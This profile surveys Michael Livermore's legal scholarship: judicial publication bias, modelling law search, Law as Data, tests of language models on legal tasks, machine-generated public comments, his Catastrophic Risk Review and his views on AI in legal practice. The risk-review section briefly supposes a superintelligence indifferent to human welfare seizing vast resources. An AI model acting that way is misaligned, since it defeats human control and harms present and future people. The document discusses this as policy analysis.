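In *The Problem of Data Bias* (2020), Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore looked for signs of this in more than 150,000 published opinions from 1970 to 2010. They used text analysis to identify each case's characteristics, then checked whether these varied with the party affiliations of the judges on the panel. They should not vary if assignment is random and publication is neutral, but the study found strong evidence that they did. It warned that the usual method can produce "biased or spurious findings" about how judges' attributes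 affect outcomes. Livermore had been worrying about such studies since his 2009 article with Judge Edwards, and this paper gave him evidence of a specific fault in them.

The study used only published cases, so it could not show what the unpublished ones would have revealed. It also does not prove that party is irrelevant. In *The Pervasive Influence of Ideology at the Federal Circuit Courts*, Alma Cohen went well beyond published opinions, examining more than 550,000 cases in which one side seemed weaker than the other. Panels with more Democratic judges were more likely to favour the weaker side. In *Judges Judging Judges* (2025), Cohen and Dehejia examined over 400,000 cases from 1985 to 2020. Panels made up only of one party's nominees were 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse a trial judge nominated by the other party. Political alignment mattered most after 2000 and in published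 cases.

The older researchers were probably right that party matters, but anyone who relies on published opinions is likely to overestimate its effect in an ordinary appeal.

Publication is connected with judges' gender and race as well as with party. Varsava (2024), a law professor who has worked with Livermore and Rockmore, found that the appeals courts are more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and by white judges than by Black judges. Opinions by women and Black judges also received fewer citations, but not once she accounted for publication. In *Judicial Dark Matter*, a related project, Varsava, Livermore and colleagues (2024) studied how women and judges of colour are spread across panels. They argued that appointing a more diverse bench will not necessarily fix the imbalances they found, because these stem partly from how courts administer their work.

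### Turning legal research into a test

Lawyers spend much of their time looking for relevant cases. It is hard to measure how well a computer does this because there is no agreed list of right answers. "Modeling Law Search as Prediction" (2021), which Livermore and Rockmore wrote with Faraz Dadgostari, Mauricio Guim and Peter Beling, avoids this problem by using the citations that judges have already chosen.

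Chau and Livermore (2024), in *Computational Legal Studies Comes of Age*, a survey of the field, describe how the model works. In outline:

1. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, reduces each Supreme Court opinion to a mixture of subjects. An opinion might be mostly tax law with some criminal procedure.
2. The program links opinions into a network, both by their citations and by the similarity of their subjects.
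3. For the opinion under test, the program receives only the mixture of subjects and must predict which cases the opinion cites. It learns a search strategy by trial and error, a technique called reinforcement learning.
4. The researchers compare its predictions with the real citations.

The model can also estimate how much lawyers value covering many legal issues relative to exploring one in depth when they search. As a search tool, it did reasonably well compared with human searchers.

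The test measures agreement with judges, which is not quite the same as good research. A judge may miss a useful precedent or cite a bad one, and a program that finds the better case will lose marks for it. Still, the test lets researchers compare two search methods on thousands of opinions without paying lawyers to grade the results.

In *The Law Search Turing Test*, Livermore and Rockmore had already considered what such a benchmark should be, starting from Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by its ability to hold a conversation. Livermore described a more practical aim on the University of Virginia podcast. A lawyer would enter a memo that describes a matter but contains no law, and the machine would return the relevant authorities. The lawyer would then revise the memo and try again, until it became almost impossible to separate the person's contribution from the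 machine's. The Santa Fe Institute credits the two men and their collaborators with an online search engine that finds legal documents and recommends others.

### *Law as Data*

Livermore and Rockmore also convened a four-day working group at that institute one December, with economists, political scientists, legal scholars and computer scientists from several countries. Their 2019 book *Law as Data* came out of the meeting, according to *'Law as Data' explores radical leap for legal analysis* (2019).

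*Law as Data* has 17 chapters, and SFI Press offers the PDF for free. The chapters range from parole hearings in California to the voices of lawyers before the Supreme Court. Livermore co-wrote four of them, including one on public comments. In the introduction, *Distant Reading the Law*, Livermore and Rockmore borrow the term "distant reading" from the literary scholar Franco Moretti, who used it for the quantitative study of literature.

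Chau and Livermore credit the book with distinguishing two ways of using computers in law. "Law as code" means writing legal rules as instructions a machine can carry out, as tax software does. A well-known attempt from 1986 turned part of the British Nationality Act into a chain of if-then statements. A computer can easily check how long an applicant has lived in the country, but the Act also requires "good character", and officials disagree about what that means. In "law as data", researchers avoid this difficulty by looking for patterns in what courts and legislatures have written, rather than trying to apply the law. They need not decide whether a legal question has a correct answer.

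In April 2021, the *Michigan Law Review* published Fagan's *Natural Language Processing for Lawyers and Judges*, a review of the book. Fagan taught law at a French business school. When Newswise announced the book, it noted that France had recently banned statistical analysis of judges' behaviour.

Livermore has also convened the Online Workshop on the Computational Analysis of Law since 2019. He called its subject matter "super eclectic" on the podcast and said scholars were applying the new tools to almost every area of law.

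### Language models arrive

*Computational Methods in Legal Analysis*, which Frankenreiter and Livermore published in 2020, surveys the field as a collection of techniques such as text mining, network analysis and machine learning. Four years later, Chau and Livermore gave large language models a separate section. The older methods require a researcher to decide in advance what to keep from a text. A word count, for example, discards word order, so "not guilty" looks much like "guilty". A language model processes the whole passage and follows instructions in ordinary English.

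Livermore, Rockmore and Felix Herron compared the old and new methods on three tasks, and Chau and Livermore report the results. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was much better than a topic model at sorting cases into administrative, bankruptcy, civil and criminal law. On law search, GPT-4 and two other chatbots did somewhat worse than a program that combined topics with citations. The third task was to trace where new legal language begins, and both the topic model method and the language model method pointed to the lower courts rather than the Supreme Court.

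GPT-4 is several generations old, so its defeat at law search is weak evidence of how a current model would do. The first results from LegalBench, a 2023 set of 162 legal reasoning tasks to which Livermore and Rockmore both contributed, are similarly dated, because the organisers tested 20 models of that period. The agreement on the third task may last longer, because it is a finding about courts and two quite different methods reached it.

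Chau and Livermore had two main worries about using language models for research. One was hallucination, the tendency to make plausible but false statements, including references to court cases that do not exist. The other was opacity, the difficulty of tracing how a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers, reached its answer. By contrast, anyone who doubts the friendliness scores can look up the word list and count again. Opacity matters more in scholarship than in a quick search because other researchers need to be able to check the result.

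They suggested combining the methods. A language model could send queries to the law search program and use the real cases that came back, which should make it less likely to invent cases. Models could also help with the old problem in the Nationality Act. Ordinary code would apply the clear rules, and a language model would read the description of an applicant and predict whether officials would find "good character". Where officials disagree, the model would give the majority's answer. Chau and Livermore wanted extensive testing first, and thought fair procedure might also require human review. Even a very accurate system would reproduce the officials' prejudices along with their judgement.

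## What posts does Livermore hold now, and what has he said about AI?

Livermore still teaches at Virginia, where he is the Class of 1957 Research Professor of Law and director of the LawTech Center. *LawTech Expert at UH Law Center Webinar Explains How the Legal Community* (2026), a University of Houston Law Center notice about a webinar where he spoke in May 2026, gives both titles. They are fairly new, since his 2024 CV lists neither.

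Livermore may share the directorship of the LawTech Center with Danielle Citron, a privacy scholar. Virginia launched the centre in November 2021, with Citron as its first director, to work on technology policy, legal texts as data and lawyers' use of technology, according to the American Law Institute's *The LawTech Center at UVA Law* (2021). In 2024 the University of Virginia School of Law named two directors, Citron and Elizabeth Rowe, an expert on trade secrets. Citron's staff profile, the law school's *Danielle Citron*, mentions a 2025 ranking of legal scholars and still lists her as director.

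In October 2023 the University of Virginia School of Law described Livermore as a public member of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. Public members serve two-year terms, so it is unclear whether he was still a member in 2026.

Livermore no longer holds two other posts, though an old biography on the Paris Institute for Advanced Study's website lists both as current. He was director of Virginia's Program in Law, Communities and the Environment (PLACE) in December 2022, but by October 2023 the law school was saying that he had "recently served" in that job. His research chair in Paris ended in 2024.

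### Public comments from machines

Livermore and six co-authors wrote the 2021 report on mass, computer-generated and fraudulent comments for the Administrative Conference. Campaigns can get thousands of people to send an agency the same letter, software can write comments, and anyone can file a comment under somebody else's name. The team's 2022 article on the subject replaced "fraudulent" with "malattributed".

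Mass mailings and falsely signed comments can cause problems even if agencies ignore how many comments they receive. Public comment is not a vote, and ten thousand copies of a letter raise the same points as one, but officials still have to find the useful comments among them. A false name wrongs the person it belongs to. It can also mislead officials when a comment reports personal experience, such as a farmer's account of what has happened to her well.

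In June 2021, the Conference recommended that agencies use software to group identical comments, and that they let people ask agencies to remove or anonymize comments wrongly filed under their names. The advice was sensible for the technology of the time, but grouping is harder now because a language model can write ten thousand letters that make the same point and have hardly a sentence in common.

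### Catastrophic Risk Review

*Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore, 2022) covers the risks of nuclear war, pandemics, engineered organisms, asteroids, climate change and advanced AI. It was a working paper for the Legal Priorities Project, a research group now called the Institute for Law & AI. Livermore argued that the US government neglects these risks mainly because of how regulatory review works, and that better economic methods alone would not fix this.

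He thought the methods had faults. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, he noted, a trillion-dollar harm 500 years from now is worth a bit over $25 today. Adding up the standard value of each life lost also understates the harm of human extinction, because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. But even if economists solved these problems, OIRA would still mostly examine the rules that agencies choose to send it. If an agency never proposes a rule on engineered viruses, OIRA has no rule to review and nobody has to calculate the cost of inaction.

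This would matter less if agencies regulated at every opportunity, because then the system would only need to restrain them. The economist William Niskanen gave a well-known reason to expect this, arguing that agency heads want bigger budgets and wider powers. Livermore was unconvinced. A bigger budget does not directly raise an agency head's pay, and it brings more hearings and controversy. Some of Trump's appointees even seemed to enjoy shrinking their agencies.

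The law also makes it easier for an agency to do nothing than to act, because inaction avoids nearly all the work of comments, OIRA review and lawsuits. One provision lets courts order action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but Livermore called it nearly a dead letter. EPA took almost eight years to answer his institute's climate petition.

Livermore thought agencies were especially likely to neglect catastrophic risks, partly because responsibility for them is unclear. During the Covid pandemic, cities, states and several federal agencies each controlled part of the response. The EPA took a leading role on climate change, but in 2022 Livermore saw no agency doing the same for advanced AI or bioengineering. He thought it was hard to identify even a default agency for them.

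Elections make matters worse, because most of the people whom a global disaster would harm live abroad or have not been born. Politicians also think in years or decades. If an asteroid has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth each year, a president has little reason to worry about it, yet the chance of a strike over 50,000 years is about 5 per cent. Livermore described an AI disaster in which a superintelligence, indifferent to human welfare, takes over vast resources for its own aims. He thought this would probably be irreversible, so it would harm many future generations, who have no vote today.

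People often ignore very small probabilities and avoid thinking about terrible events they feel unable to prevent. They may also play down a risk because they dislike the remedy, and Livermore thought many people might find closer government supervision of AI intrusive. He conceded that psychology can also make people take a risk more seriously, since films make some disasters very easy to imagine.

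He proposed that OIRA look for these risks. The office had done similar things before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" asking them to act on particular problems. Livermore thought the most successful was perhaps the one urging the Food and Drug Administration to proceed with trans fat labels. Under Obama, OIRA told agencies to search their existing rules for ones worth changing, and they found several hundred changes expected to yield billions of dollars in net savings. Livermore admitted that neither effort had overwhelming results and that both may have taken staff away from more valuable work.

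The new review would go roughly as follows:

1. The president issues an executive order telling OIRA to convene a working group from across the government.
2. Agencies send the group preliminary plans for dealing with catastrophic risks.
3. The public comments on the plans, and can suggest risks or remedies that the agencies missed.
4. The group weighs the options by their costs and benefits and makes recommendations. These can include new laws or research funding as well as rules.
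5. Once the group has dealt with the backlog, OIRA repeats the exercise from time to time.

Livermore wanted extra money for this because OIRA was already badly overstretched. He also wanted the review to stick to net benefits. A review based on the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that governments should act against serious dangers before the evidence is complete, might seem outside OIRA's job.

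Richard Murphy reviewed the essay favourably in March 2023 for Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars recommend work they like, although he is wary of cost-benefit analysis. He complained that the method's numbers tend to hide value judgements. As an example of a strained valuation, he cited the one for prison rape, which Livermore's institute had pressed the Department of Justice to make.

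Murphy still thought the proposal "sounds terrific". He suspected that agencies were missing worthwhile measures, and that the best of these might be so obviously beneficial that disputes about method would hardly matter. He added that many progressives dislike cost-benefit analysis because they see it as a way to block good rules, while this proposal would use it to prompt agencies to act.

His hope about method seems better founded for asteroids than for AI. A $1 billion programme to prevent a $10 trillion disaster pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that disaster by one in 10,000. Astronomers can estimate how often large rocks hit the Earth, and NASA tested a defence in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid and changing its orbit. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence, so the result would depend heavily on whose guess the working group adopted.

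The plan also needs a president to start it. Livermore had good reasons for thinking that elected politicians neglect these risks, and those reasons apply to presidents too.

### The Paris project

The Paris chair gave Livermore a year to think about AI alongside his older subject, the environment. He started from the apparent contradiction that people now influence nature almost everywhere while creating rival forms of intelligence that could eventually challenge their dominance. He thought both developments raised a similar problem for law, because in each case risks arise when human society interacts with systems that may adapt and pursue goals.

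Livermore hoped people working on environmental law and AI could learn from each other. Environmental lawyers have long debated whether nature matters only because it is useful to people, and he thought that debate was relevant to governing AI. He also thought environmental policy might draw on research into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. In late 2023 he also gave a talk in Rennes on "paradoxes in AI governance" and a keynote on AI at Paris-Saclay University.

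The comparison fits some parts of nature better than others. Bacteria adapt to antibiotics, and a health agency that forgets this will fail, but a warming atmosphere has no goals. AI systems also differ from nature in practice because companies design them, and a government can regulate those companies.

### AI in legal practice

In December 2022, eight days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Livermore gave a keynote in Abu Dhabi to computer scientists who work on legal texts. In an interview beforehand with the University of Virginia School of Law (2022), he said AI would be bad for lawyers whose main contribution is simple database searches. He thought lawyers who frame arguments creatively or understand a client's business would gain, because they could spend more time on that work. He also expected generally good news for Virginia's graduates, though the school's news office had an interest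 in that answer.

This assumes that AI stays at the simpler end of the work. Livermore thought a computer would probably be able to write something like a legal opinion "maybe in 10 years", but chatbots were producing passable imitations within a year or so. It is also unclear how young lawyers would learn to frame an argument without first spending some years on simple searches.

He also claimed that "the process of making law is a human process," which does not depend on the forecast. A computer might work out whether a state's abortion ban is lawful under current doctrine, he said, but it could not take part in the political debate about whether the Constitution should protect a right to abortion. Taken literally, this no longer holds up, since any chatbot can now argue either side at length. It makes more sense as a claim about who is entitled to decide, because citizens, unlike computers,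 have to live under the answer.

Livermore was also doubtful about selling predictions of Supreme Court decisions to businesses. The Court deliberately takes hard cases, often ones on which lower courts disagree, and it has decided too few of them to train a model well.

By the May 2026 webinar, which drew about 300 people, he was putting more weight on the models' mistakes. He said large language models are "in no way oracles". They are good for summaries and help with drafting, he said, but "very bad at just telling you facts about the world". He said research was still finding substantial hallucination, including invented cases that had got law firms into trouble with judges. He thought the models' fluent English was part of the danger because it leads readers to lower their guard. He said the models also struggle when the law changes because they learn from old data. He also raised concerns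 about bias and about lawyers' duties of competence and confidentiality.

Invented cases have reached the courts. Law360's *Legal Tech & AI* reports that an Oregon appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 for a brief with fabricated citations and quotations found nowhere in the state's case law. But such a penalty is weak evidence of how often the tools fail, because nobody counts the briefs in which AI made no mistakes or the lawyer caught them. According to Stanford Law School's *News & Announcements*, the editors of a special section on legal AI in the scientific journal PNAS note that lawyers' growing reliance on language models has led to calls for more information about how likely and how severe the errors are.

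Livermore's warning applies most strongly to a model that answers from memory. A tool that first searches an up-to-date database should invent fewer cases and miss fewer changes in the law. Livermore and Bao Kham Chau had recommended a version of this approach in 2024. Such a tool can still misdescribe a real case, which is harder to catch than a fake one because the cited case exists. His advice to "match the tools to the task" therefore seems sounder than his blanket statement about facts.

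Many lawyers and courts are adopting the tools anyway. Most of California's 58 superior courts have decided to allow generative AI in their work, and the law firm Goodwin Procter wants 90 per cent of its employees to use AI in their everyday work by the end of 2026, Law360 reports. The University of Virginia School of Law is preparing its students for such firms. In November 2026 its *New Course Aims to Strengthen Students’ AI Skills* (2026) announced the AI and Legal Tools Lab, where students build AI tools as well as use them. Quinn Curtis, who wrote a short article with Livermore in 2014, teaches the lab.
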